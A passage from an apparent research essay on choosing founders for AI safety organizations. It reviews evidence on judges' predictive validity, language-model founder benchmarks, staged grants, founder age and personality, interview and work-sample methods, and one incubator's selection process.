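Professional investors' records look more like the Nigerian result. Kerr and colleagues found only weak correlations between investors' assessments at the time of funding and the companies' later performance. Scott and colleagues object that such studies follow only the ventures investors funded. This is the range restriction problem again, so investors may be better at rejecting bad ventures than the correlations suggest.

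### Language models that score founders

A language model can read thousands of applications cheaply and apply the same instructions to each. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether such models can pick successful founders. It contains 9,000 anonymized profiles, mostly of people who started American companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, jobs and any earlier companies they had sold or taken public. A founder counts as a success if the new company was later sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million.

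By this standard about 1.9 percent of founders succeed. The test raises the share to 9 percent to give enough successes to study. Founders count as failures if their companies raised between $100,000 and $4 million and then had no sale, public offering or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that did moderately well is in neither group, which probably makes the test easier than an investor's real decision.

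The main measure is precision, the share of the founders picked who succeed. It depends heavily on the base rate. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) puts the precision of Y Combinator at 14.0 percent and of leading venture capital firms at 23.0 percent on the test's scale, but their actual precision was 3.2 and 5.6 percent. The last column below converts the precision of four of the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested from the test's scale to the real-world one, assuming that each model would still find the same share of successes and wrongly pick the same share of failures.

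| Who picks | Precision if 9% succeed | Share of all successes found | Precision if 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.0% | – | 1.9% |
| Y Combinator | 14.0% | – | 3.2% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23.0% | – | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

GPT-4o did somewhat better than the leading investors. DeepSeek-V3 appeared to do far better, but it picked only about 40 of the 9,000 founders, about 24 of whom succeeded. The comparison with investors is also rough, because investors can choose only among the companies that approach them and must compete for the best ones.

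Later work has improved slightly on these results. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* had GPT-5.2 write explicit rules for judging founders, kept the ones that worked, and reached 37.5 percent precision, equivalent to about 10.5 percent at the real base rate. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, combined 28 facts about each founder's career in a statistical model. On profiles the model had not seen, its precision was 32.8 percent. It found 73 of 405 successful founders and wrongly picked 151 others.

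Most of that performance came from a single rule: pick anyone who had already sold a company or taken one public. But 84 percent of the successful founders had done neither, and they looked much like the unsuccessful founders on every career measure Ihlamur tried. More than 120 experiments with different methods reached about the same limit. Ihlamur attributes this limit to the data, which contain nothing about the idea, the rest of the team or the state of the market. If so, stronger models will help mainly when they are given more information than a résumé contains.

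A model may also predict correctly because it recognizes a founder and remembers what happened to the company. Chen and colleagues asked models to name 300 of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identified 77 percent from profiles that left out only the founder's name and earlier exits, and 15 percent from fully anonymized ones. DeepSeek-R1, without web search, identified 17 percent from the less anonymized profiles and about 1 percent from the fully anonymized ones. GPT-4o's precision in judging founders was 29.1 percent on the fully anonymized profiles and 45.8 percent on the less anonymized ones. The less anonymized profiles also contained more useful detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains more of the improvement.

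*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a way to check for this kind of memory. Researchers measure how much probability a model gives to a company's result having been "up" or "down" rather than "unknown". If the model gives little probability to "unknown", it probably learned the result in training, and researchers can then test whether this affects its forecasts.

A program can't have this problem with its current applicants, because their results aren't known yet. But if it tests a model on past founders, it may trust the model too much. Fame can also skew a model's predictions even when the outcome isn't in its training data. AI safety is a small field in which many candidates have written under their own names for years, so a model may rate a frequently mentioned person above an equally able outsider. Removing names would help only a little if the application describes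 a well-known project.

In *YC Bench*, Benhenda (2026) studied 196 startups in one Y Combinator batch. Counting Google mentions from before the application deadline was enough to identify 6 of the 11 that performed best by the time they presented to investors. However, the measure of performance includes web visibility, so the method partly used earlier fame to predict later fame. A safety program that judged its founders by the attention they received could have the same problem.

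In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked for forecasts before anybody knew the results, so the models could not have remembered them. They wrote anonymous 500-word summaries of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Models and people then ranked the projects by how much they would raise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the real order. The correlations for three investors with business school training ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the correlation for the combined ranking of 346 managers was 0.19. Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's was less accurate than using the model's alone.

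This is the strongest evidence that models can beat people at this kind of judgment. But the task was to predict how much the public would pledge to a described product within a few weeks, which is very different from predicting whether a person can run an organization for five years. With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor also fell just short of statistical significance.

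Although the managers' overall ranking was poor, their top five projects raised 85 percent as much as the five that did best, compared with 50 percent for the most accurate investor's top five. A program that can back only a few founders needs judges who can recognize the very best applicants, even if they rank the mediocre ones incorrectly.

### Twenty places for 200 applicants

Suppose a program receives 200 applications for 20 places, and 10 percent of the applicants would succeed if chosen. If it chose at random, it would expect to pick 2 of the 20 potential successes. If it instead took the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and both scores and later performance followed a bell curve, it would expect 2.7 successes with a validity of 0.1, which is roughly what the MIT mentors achieved. It would expect about 3.4 with a validity of 0.2 and about 5.3 with 0.4.

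Even a validity of 0.2 is well worth having, because it gives the program 70 percent more successes than a lottery and requires only that someone read the applications carefully. But at 0.4, which is better than most of the human judges in these studies achieved, almost 15 of the 20 applicants who would have succeeded are still among the 180 rejected, and nearly 15 of the 20 accepted founders would not succeed. A program that gets five good organizations from 20 places might therefore seem to be choosing badly even though it is choosing very well.

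In this example, an accepted applicant has about a 27 percent chance of success and a rejected one about 8 percent. A rejection is therefore informative, but it isn't enough reason for a candidate to give up, and programs have good reason to let people apply again with new evidence. Programs also have little reason to spend weeks ranking applicants close to the cutoff, because a score this weak barely distinguishes between them.

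### Small grants before large ones

If nobody can predict well from an application which ventures will succeed, a funder can pay to find out more. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that a new venture's chances are low, extremely uneven and unknowable until someone invests in it. An early investment therefore partly pays for an experiment, and the investor can use the result to decide whether to invest more. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, think such experiments are particularly valuable for startups because most fail completely and a few do extremely well.

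In a hypothetical case, the same 200 people apply to a funder with $20 million, a founder needs $1 million to succeed, and the funder's scores have a validity of 0.2. If the funder gives $1 million to each of the top 20, it can expect 3.4 successes. It could instead give $100,000 to each of the top 100, watch them work for a year, and then give $1 million to each of the best ten. About 13 of the 20 applicants who could succeed would receive a first grant.

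The result depends on how much the funder learns during the year. If its judgment of the year's work has a validity of 0.6 among those 100 people, about 4.6 of the final ten will succeed, for the same total spending. At a validity of 0.4, about 3.2 will succeed, slightly fewer than if the funder had backed 20 people at the start. Staging therefore helps only when the first grant produces much better evidence than the application did. A funder that makes small grants and then uses another written proposal to decide may get little for its money.

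Coefficient Giving's pre-seed and seed grants already follow this pattern. They work as an experiment only if the first stage includes the parts of the job that are hardest to judge on paper, such as recruiting somebody good, dropping a failing plan, or getting an AI company or government agency to use a result. The funder and founder could agree beforehand on what counts as progress, so that it is harder for either to explain away a poor year.

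Large early bets still make sense in some cases. A secure computing facility can't be built at a tenth of its size for a tenth of the cost, and a senior engineer may refuse to leave a good job for one year's money with no promise of more. If staging deters the strongest candidates, it lowers the base rate and could lose more than it gains. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also warn that experimenting has drawbacks, which can change what kinds of innovation take place. In AI safety, yearly reviews would tend to favor work with quick, visible results over research that takes three years to produce any. A hundred small grants also start more potentially harmful projects than 20 large ones, though each project has less money to do harm with.

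### Applying these results to AI safety organizations

All of these studies measure commercial results, and survival is probably the least useful one for judging a nonprofit. Three years after the Nigerian competition, almost 94 percent of winners were running a business, compared with 58 percent of the others. The organizers had picked most of the winners by lottery, so the money they won explains much of that gap. An AI safety nonprofit likewise survives as long as somebody funds it. Scott and colleagues rejected survival as a measure even for companies, because it depends heavily on the industry. Life science ventures, for example, take longer to fail than web services.

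Coefficient Giving warns founders that profit may not track a company's effect on safety. Under commercial measures, every closure also counts as a failure, even a wise one. MIT's mentoring service does not judge its work by sales, and one of its staff counted it as a success when someone discovered that their idea was not viable. GovAI similarly counts it as a success when an entrepreneur in residence decides not to launch.

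Among the winners in the Nigerian data, the judges' score for job creation predicted how many people a firm went on to employ, while their score for overall promise predicted nothing. This hints that judges may forecast a specific result better than success in general. A safety program could therefore ask its assessors how likely a team is to hire a capable research lead within a year, or to get an AI company to adopt its test within two years, and later check the forecasts. These outcomes don't measure reduced risk, but people can agree on whether they happened.

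Checking whether the scores predict success will take much longer, because the cohorts are small. If the program with 200 applicants and 20 places used a score with a validity of 0.4, range restriction would shrink the correlation among accepted founders to about 0.18. The program would need results from roughly 250 founders for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation, which would take more than 12 years at 20 founders a year. Several programs could reach that number sooner by scoring applicants on the same questions and pooling the results. They could also track the applicants they reject, and fill a few places by lottery among applicants near the cutoff, as the Nigerian organizers did on a much larger scale.

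## Studies of founders' backgrounds and personality

If judges can tell only a little from a plan or a pitch, a program might do better with facts about the person, such as age, work history and temperament. Researchers have compared such facts with the results of many thousands of companies. Some study who becomes a founder, others who raises money, and others whose company grows or gets sold. Their findings differ by outcome, and a trait that helps someone raise money can be associated with worse results afterward.

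### Age and industry experience

The best data on founders concern their age. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined US administrative records on firms, workers and owners, so its sample did not depend on which companies had attracted investors or press coverage. Founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new companies were on average 45 when they started them, compared with about 42 for all founders. A 50-year-old founder was about 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to reach that top group. The pattern was similar in high-technology industries, in startup hubs, and among companies that were successfully sold or went public.

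Founders who had worked for at least three years in the same narrow industry as their startup were 85 percent more likely to build a highly successful company than founders with no relevant experience.

Neither result is a reason to choose people by age. Extreme growth is so rare that almost no founder in either age group achieves it, and age probably stands in for savings, contacts and practice at managing people, which a selector can ask about directly. Older people may also give up a senior job to start a company only when they have an unusually good idea.

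"The same industry" is harder to define in AI safety, because nobody has 15 years of experience testing language models for dangerous abilities. Some problems resemble work in an older field. For example, people have spent whole careers protecting valuable data from foreign governments, and Coefficient Giving's Navigators program asks for that kind of background. For alignment research, the closest equivalent may be a few years in the field itself. This would fit the rule of thumb from Neel, a MATS mentor, that organizations rarely go well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Programs that recruit mainly among students and recent graduates draw on the group with the lowest success rates in the commercial data. They may still be right to do so if few experienced people will apply, but they should expect to supply some of the missing experience through advisers or a co-founder.

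Experience may also be more useful than personality for selecting founders. *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs* (Kerr, Kerr and Xu, 2017), a review of research since 2000, describes a survey by Lee and Tsang of 168 Chinese entrepreneurs in Singapore. Founders who believed they controlled their own fate had larger and faster-growing firms, but industry and management experience explained growth better than any personality trait did.

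### Personality and the decision to start a company

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Researchers usually measure these traits with a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves.

Zhao and Seibert's 2006 meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, is the standard comparison of entrepreneurs and managers. Entrepreneurs were more open and conscientious than managers, less neurotic and less agreeable, and about equally extraverted. Each difference was small, though all five traits together had a correlation of 0.37 with being an entrepreneur. In 2010, Zhao, Seibert and Lumpkin pooled 60 studies and found that the traits together had a correlation of 0.36 with the intention to start a business and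 0.31 with how well the business performed.

A correlation of 0.31 explains about 10 percent of the variation in performance, which seems better than most of the judges in Nigeria and at MIT did. The correlation would probably be lower when predicting how new founders will perform, because a formula that combines five traits always fits the data it was built on better than it fits new people. And if founders answer the questionnaire when the business is already running, a good year may have made them calmer and more confident, which would also raise the correlation.

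Kerr and colleagues call the link between founders' personality and company performance "woefully understudied". They think the best study would follow a large, representative group for years and measure personality before anyone decides to found a company. The few studies that come close mostly predict who becomes a founder. In a long-running US survey, Levine and Rubinstein found that people who later ran an incorporated business had believed more strongly that their own decisions shaped their lives. Hansemark followed students from a Swedish entrepreneurship program for 11 years and found that the same belief predicted which men started a business, but not which women did. The desire for achievement did not predict who started one.

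Founders seem to differ from the people they work beside. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, surveyed people at four sites of an American coworking center and used a prize lottery to observe how much risk they would take. Founders accepted more risk than hired chief executives, inventors and other employees, even when the stakes were small. They were also the most confident in their own abilities. These findings describe founders as a group and may not distinguish strong founders from weak ones.

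For *What 20,000 People Taught Us About Entrepreneurship and Startups*, Greenberg and Over built an online quiz from the advice of well-known investors and founders. More than 20,000 people took it, about a third of whom had started a company. Given the answers of one founder and one non-founder, a statistical model picked out the founder 79 percent of the time. Among founders, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the money raised (on a logarithmic scale) and 0.30 with a measure of success based on funding, sale price and valuation.

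People who called themselves rule breakers, or said that others might describe them as an "animal" in their work, were more likely to have started a company. Contrary to some popular advice, these answers did not predict success among founders. Willingness to take large risks correlated with both founding (0.29) and success (0.21). Success also correlated with taking the initiative (0.22) and seeking criticism of new work (0.14).

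Among the founders studied, those who said they would most want a new company to have an impact had raised more money (a correlation of 0.18), and those who would most want it to be fun had raised less (−0.21). This is mildly encouraging for Coefficient Giving, which wants founders who care more about solving problems than about profit. But founders who said they knew how to make something sound good "even if it's not" also did slightly better than those who said they never sugar-coated things. A company's customers eventually find out if its product isn't good, but a nonprofit founder with the same talent could go on winning grants for years.

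Everyone in this sample reported their own personality and success after the outcome was known, so someone who had raised $20 million may have rated themselves as more proactive because of it. Participants also took the quiz out of curiosity, with nothing at stake, whereas someone applying for a grant can easily work out which answers sound best. The quiz would probably predict success less well if a program used it in its application form.

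A newer questionnaire has much more striking results but a more basic problem. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (Danilovska, Klados and colleagues, 2026) used 31 new questions about qualities such as resilience, curiosity and courage in making decisions to compare 6,142 successful founders with 2,004 corporate managers and 1,861 people who hoped to start a company. The gaps ranged from 0.83 to 1.77 standard deviations. At the largest gap, the average founder would score higher than 96 percent of the comparison group if scores follow a bell curve.

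Danilovska and colleagues left out founders who had not met their standard of success, on the grounds that those founders' fortunes could still change. The study therefore can't show whether the questionnaire separates successful founders from unsuccessful ones, which is what an incubator would use it for. The groups also differed in age. About 55 percent of the aspiring founders were under 30, compared with 5.5 percent of the successful ones. A 45-year-old who has built a company may score high on resilience because of experience gained since starting out. The six qualities account for 71 percent of the shared variation in people's answers, not 71 percent of the variation in success. Danilovska and colleagues say that only a study following founders over time could show whether the questionnaire predicts results.

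### Technology founders' personalities, inferred from Twitter

Two large studies estimated founders' personalities from their Twitter posts instead of questionnaires. This prevents applicants from simply choosing flattering answers, though they could start tailoring their posts if they learned that selectors read them.

Freiberg and Matz (2023), in *Founder personality and entrepreneurial outcomes*, studied 10,541 pairs of founders and startups. According to Columbia Business School, where both worked, they trained a model on 65,598 Facebook users who had taken personality tests. They then applied it to founders' tweets from the two years before each company began, so the company's later success could not have affected them. The study therefore comes closer than most to measuring personality when a program would have to choose. They took data on the startups' outcomes from Crunchbase, a directory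 of startups.

The table compares their findings with the 2010 meta-analysis of intentions. The funding and exit figures are for a founder who scores one standard deviation higher on the trait, the scale used in Columbia Business School's summary for investors. An exit is a sale of the company or a public offering. The last column covers only startups that had raised money.

| Trait | Intention to start a business | First funding round | Exit |
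|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Higher | 5% more likely to raise one | No clear link |
| Conscientiousness | Higher | About $170,000 more, from fewer investors | 15% less likely |
| Extraversion | Higher | No clear link | No clear link |
| Agreeableness | No clear link | 5% more likely to raise one | No clear link |
| Neuroticism | Lower | About $90,000 less, from fewer investors | 16% less likely |

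These effects are modest. If 20 of every 100 funded startups were eventually sold or went public, the figure for founders one standard deviation more neurotic than average would be about 17. Estimating personality from tweets is imprecise, which usually makes real relationships look weaker than they are.

Conscientiousness is associated with more money at the start and fewer exits later. Freiberg and Matz think that careful, organized people may adapt too slowly in a fast-moving industry. Selection by investors could also explain the pattern. If investors like conscientious founders, they will back some who have mediocre ideas, while a disorganized founder will need a very good idea to get the same money. Among funded companies, the conscientious founders would then have worse ideas on average, and so fewer exits, even if conscientiousness did no harm. They might also be less inclined to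 sell.

This result deserves little weight either way when selecting founders for AI safety organizations.

A team that handles unreleased models or looks for dangerous abilities in them needs careful people, and it does not aim to sell the organization.

McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, used a larger sample of 21,187 startups. They counted a company as successful if it was acquired, acquired another company, or went public, and about 16 percent met this definition. A commercial IBM service estimated 30 narrower traits from each founder's posts. McCarthy and colleagues do not say that they used only posts from before the founding. They rely on evidence that adult personality is stable, but acknowledge that a business failure can change how a founder writes online.

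McCarthy and colleagues' best-known finding is that personality alone could distinguish entrepreneurs from employees with 82.5 percent accuracy. The entrepreneurs had all raised more than $100,000. The employees came from the 112 occupations whose members most rarely start companies, and McCarthy and colleagues give cashiers, zoologists and detectives as examples. Few applicants to an AI safety incubator come from jobs like these, so the accuracy figure may not apply to them. Even in the general population, the test would be a poor way to find founders. If 10 people in 1,000 were founders, it would pick out about 8 of them and 119 non-founders.

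In this comparison, founders stood out from employees for their taste for novelty, lack of modesty and high level of activity. A comparison with employees can't show that these traits make one founder more successful than another.

McCarthy and colleagues also sorted founders into six personality types and found three combinations of three founders that were more than twice as likely to succeed as other combinations. Six types can form 56 trios, and the companies in the data average only about 1.2 founders, so the data must include few companies with each trio. A program should not match co-founders by these types.

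### Academic founders

A program may learn more from a candidate's occupation than from their temperament, especially when many candidates are researchers. *Different founders, different venture outcomes* (Roche, Conti and Rothaermel, 2020) studied 2,998 founders of 1,723 biomedical startups. Companies started by academics were less likely than others to be sold or go public.

Biomedicine is a useful comparison because its products depend on difficult science, so if research skill were enough for a founder in any field, it should be enough there. The result fits Lazear's argument that founders are limited by their weakest skill. But it could also arise because academics start companies around earlier and riskier discoveries, or because professors who keep their university posts can work on the company only part-time. If so, it would be a reason to ask researchers whether they will leave their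 jobs and how far their work is from being usable, but not to prefer someone who knows less science.

If an academic founder's company produced an important method and then closed, the founder would also count as a failure in these data. In AI safety, the same founder might have done what the funder hoped, because other laboratories can adopt a published method for free.

### Replacing a founder

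When a scientist turns out to be a poor manager, a company can hire a different chief executive. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, examined whether this helps companies backed by venture capital. Companies that replace a founder do worse than companies that don't, but investors usually step in when a company is already in trouble, so this comparison doesn't show that replacing a founder hurts the company.

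Ewens and Marx addressed the problem by using changes in the law. Between 1995 and 2016, 14 American states changed their rules on noncompete agreements, which restrict employees from leaving to join a competitor. These changes made it easier or harder for startups to recruit an outside executive, for reasons unrelated to how any one startup was doing. Comparing companies on this basis, they found that replacing founders improved performance.

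If the same were true of AI safety organizations, selectors could worry less about management skill, because they could back an excellent researcher and bring in a manager when the organization outgrew the researcher. This is harder in a nonprofit for several reasons.

Venture investors own part of the company and usually sit on its board, so they can vote a founder out. A nonprofit's funder has no ownership stake, and if it wants a new leader, it can refuse to renew the grant, but this may close the organization. The board could dismiss the founder, but its members may be reluctant to because the founder often recruited them.

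Nonprofit founders who step aside give up their salary and position and gain only the knowledge that the work continues, whereas company founders who step aside keep their shares and become richer if their successor does well.

The largest difficulty in replacing a founder comes from how funders choose. Tailwind and Constellation both ask, in effect, why this person should build this organization. If a grant depends on the answer, replacing the person removes the reason for the grant, and the board can't be sure the funding will continue. Staff may also have joined to work on the founder's research ideas. A successor would need enough judgment to continue those ideas or drop them, and the original problem was a shortage of people who have that judgment and can also manage.

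In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Kidd disagreed about the effects of putting people without a research background in charge. Habryka said that nobody with research experience had led the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years, and he strongly wished this had been different. He also thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, which made the program harder to steer. Kidd was not convinced that researchers should have led the Centre. He added that Open Philanthropy, which Habryka had criticized for poor strategic understanding, had employed or worked with several excellent researchers. If both are right about Open Philanthropy, employing or working with excellent researchers does not guarantee that their judgment will influence an organization's decisions.

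A funder could make it easier to replace a founder by settling some terms at the start. It could promise to continue its support under a new leader it approved, and insist on at least two board members the founder did not choose. The founder could agree to become chief scientist once the staff reached a certain size. Selectors would also learn something useful if a founder refused even to discuss these terms.

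### Who founded six AI safety organizations

When asked whom he meant by successful founders, Kidd listed the founders of about 16 organizations. The table covers six of them that do technical research. All are nonprofits except Goodfire, which is a company, and Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit project. "Operator" here means someone whose main job is running the organization rather than its research.

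| Organization | Founders and their earlier work | Researcher paired with an operator at the start? | Who ran it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, a machine learning researcher, with other researchers | No; a chief operating officer joined soon after | Hobbhahn |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave, an AI researcher at Berkeley; Karl Berzins, on operations | Yes | Gleave |
| Goodfire | Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, from the recruiting startup RippleMatch; Tom McGrath, a researcher at Google DeepMind | Yes | Ho |
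| METR | Beth Barnes, a safety researcher at OpenAI | No | Barnes |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, from the research institute MIRI; Nate Thomas; Bill Zito | Yes; Thomas was the first chief executive | Shlegeris |
| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor; Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT | No; both were researchers | Steinhardt |

Researchers ran five of the six organizations in 2025. The exception was Goodfire, which sells products and whose chief executive had already built a company. Redwood replaced its first chief executive with another of its founders. The funders and staff already knew him, which avoided much of the difficulty of bringing in an outsider.

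Half of the organizations began with both a researcher and an operator. Apollo began without an operator but added one soon afterward, so a program might reasonably give more weight to whether a research founder recognizes the need for an operator than to whether they already have one.

The table can't show what causes success, because it contains only survivors that Kidd thought had done well. Just as many pairs of researchers and operators may have started organizations that closed within two years. A better comparison would start with every organization that received a first grant in, say, 2022, including those that have since closed, and record the same facts about each. Funders already have most of that information in their grant files.

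## Evidence on interviews, test tasks and work trials

Facts about a founder's past predict success only weakly, so programs also interview applicants and set them tasks. Employers use these methods too, and personnel psychologists have spent a century measuring how well each one predicts performance in ordinary jobs. Most of their studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. Founders have no supervisor, so the results are more useful for ranking the methods than for estimating how well a program will choose founders.

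### How each method works

Most programs start with an application form. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 methods, found that giving applicants points for training and experience had a validity of only 0.11, compared with 0.45 for the "behavioral consistency" method. An employer using this method asks experienced supervisors what separates the best performers from the worst, asks applicants to describe past achievements that show those qualities, and scores the answers against a scale of sample achievements.

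The achievements can come from a different job or volunteering, which helps when applicants have never founded anything. A form could ask about the last time the applicant persuaded someone to join a project without secure funding, and assessors could compare the answers with examples from earlier cohorts.

References had a validity of 0.26, though the studies predate the lawsuits that made many American employers unwilling to criticize former staff. References may carry more weight in AI safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that references from top advisers are one reason MATS alumni have done well at starting organizations. He said a researcher can publish an excellent paper and get a reference from a leading scientist, but he sees no equally clear path for founders. A scientist's reference is mainly evidence about research, and someone who has spent 15 years in another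 industry may know nobody the selectors trust.

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions, usually drawn from an analysis of the job, and scores each answer. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an overall impression.

A work sample is a simulation of part of the job, such as repairing a series of defective electric motors. For founders, this is usually a timed task, perhaps an hour to criticize a plan or draft a budget. MATS, which mostly selects researchers, uses a standard coding test to screen applicants for some of its mentors. One mentor sets a ten-hour test, which Kidd thinks takes a lot of effort but is extremely good at identifying very good people.

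In a tryout, the longest method, an employer hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall short of a standard set beforehand. Tryouts had a validity of 0.44, no better than some much cheaper methods. In Schmidt and Hunter's experience, supervisors dislike dismissing marginal performers and gradually lower the standard to avoid it. Coefficient Giving's Navigators term is a tryout of up to two years, and its staff could feel the same pressure to lower their standard. Having someone who had not worked with the participants judge their final proposals would help.

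Courses and fellowships can also serve as tryouts, even when nobody designed them that way. The five participants in the MATS pilot all came from an introductory course on AI safety. Kidd, one of the five, visited the organizers in Berkeley and gave them a list of recommendations. They invited him to help run the next program, and he has co-led MATS ever since.

### Lower estimates, and a dispute about them

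For more than 20 years, Schmidt and Hunter's ranking of selection methods was standard, with work samples first and structured interviews and tests of general mental ability just behind. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that most of the figures were too high and moved structured interviews to first place. The table uses the comparison from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Validity varies between workplaces, and the last column gives the level it should exceed in about nine in ten of them.

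| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine of ten workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire, weighted by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
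| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In the earlier example of a program with 200 applicants, 20 places and 20 potential successes, if the 2022 figures held for founders, the expected number of successes would be about 3.4 with unstructured interviews, 4.6 with a work sample and 5.5 with structured interviews. But Sackett and colleagues warn that the validity of structured interviews is 0.42 "plus or minus .24". The program would expect 3.3 successes at the bottom of that range, about the same as with unstructured interviews, and 8.7 at the top. They suspect that careful design accounts for some of this variation. Combining methods would also help. If structured-interview and work-sample scores correlated at 0.3, using both would raise the validity to about 0.47 and the expected successes to about six.

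The dispute is about how to correct for range restriction. Suppose an employer hires the half of its applicants who score highest on a test. Their scores will be only 60 percent as spread out as all applicants' scores, and the standard correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to about 0.40. Now suppose the employer had instead hired by interview, and researchers gave the test to its existing staff. If interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, the staff's test scores will still be about 92 percent as spread out as all applicants' scores, and the correction raises 0.25 to only 0.27.

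About 80 percent of the studies in these reviews tested existing staff. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviewers had calculated the large correction from studies of applicants and then applied it to every study. The lower figure for work samples probably reflects newer studies instead, because Schmidt and Hunter had no data with which to correct the earlier one.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that employers periodically recheck the methods they already use. Employers may therefore have hired their existing staff using the test that researchers are studying, in which case the large correction would be right. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, responded by citing an older review of mental ability tests. The average correlation with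 performance was 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 among applicants whose employers ignored the test, and 0.26 among applicants whose employers used it to hire. One would expect this pattern if range restriction mattered mainly where employers had used the test.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object to the ranking itself. Sackett and colleagues corrected only some of the figures for range restriction, so a gap between two methods might come from the correction. The ranking also compares interviews, a method, with mental ability, a trait that interviews partly measure. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (August 2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, replied that most of these objections are unrelated to their rule against correcting a figure without sound information about the spread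 of scores.

In both the 1998 and 2022 figures, structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, so a program can use them without settling which figures are right. Writing the questions and a scoring guide takes a few days. It is much less certain whether interviews predict better than work samples, and for founders that depends on whether anyone can design a good sample of the job.

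### Why founding is hard to sample

Work samples suit jobs with known tasks and applicants who can already do them. Founders of a testing laboratory and of an advocacy group do quite different work, and many applicants have never done either kind.

Sackett and colleagues also distinguish typical performance from maximum performance. In the 1980s, US Army researchers had observers with checklists watch soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio. Most people try their hardest when watched for a short time, but a founder's results depend more on how they work unsupervised over many months, including after a funder turns them down. An hour-long task can show whether someone writes clearly or can spot the weak step in a theory of change. But the problem and deadline are already set, and choosing the problem is much of a founder's job. A group that tried to match AI safety co-founders in 2022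 also said that artificial tasks make poor tests.

Selectors can look for self-directed work in an applicant's past. They could ask about the longest project the applicant kept going without a boss, what the applicant abandoned along the way, and who else was involved, and then call that person. This combines the behavioral consistency method with a reference check, and the reference can come from outside AI safety.

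Work-sample tests are also easier to design when the project is fixed in advance. *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track* describes a new route into the program of Ambitious Impact, a nonprofit incubator. Candidates apply to build one specific charity, such as a group that persuades governments to spend foreign aid on better-tested programs. Selectors would learn more from asking candidates for that charity to prepare for a meeting with a budget official than from giving them a general reasoning exercise. A founder call that lists wanted projects, such as Tailwind, could set similar tasks for applicants who choose from the list. These tasks would be less useful for applicants with their own ideas, because each would need a different task and the scores would be hard to compare.

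### How a Latin American incubator chose 20 founders

Theory of Change Makers helps people start nonprofits in Spanish-speaking Latin America. For its first cohort, it chose 20 people from nearly 200 applicants in 19 countries, using an application form, trial tasks and interviews. Like AI safety incubators, it had to judge people before they had an organization, though it works on problems such as poverty and health.

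For the last and hardest interview question, interviewers gave everyone the same facts about the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, and a short explanation of cost-effectiveness. They then asked what the applicant would tell a donor choosing between that charity and the applicant's future organization. In one of the best answers, the applicant admitted that the same money could buy a thousand nets, pointed out that somebody had once taken a risk on the malaria charity too, and promised to measure and publish results. The question works as a small work sample, since founders have to make this argument to funders. An AI safety program could substitute an established organization in the applicant's area, though it would have no comparable figure for what a dollar achieves there.

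Many applicants proposed organizations that would tackle poverty, education, health and the environment at once. When interviewers explained why they preferred a single intervention, virtually everyone agreed to narrow their plans. The program took this as an encouraging sign of open-mindedness, but it is weak evidence because applicants have good reason to agree with the people deciding whether to admit them. Asking applicants to come back a week later with the narrower plan would have shown who could carry out the change.

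The program also asked why people wanted to found something. Some had lived close to poverty or discrimination, some had worked on the problem professionally, and a few liked the idea of being a founder. Staff watched for resentment, ego and a need for power. They planned to repeat the questions during the program and at the end to see whether motives had changed.

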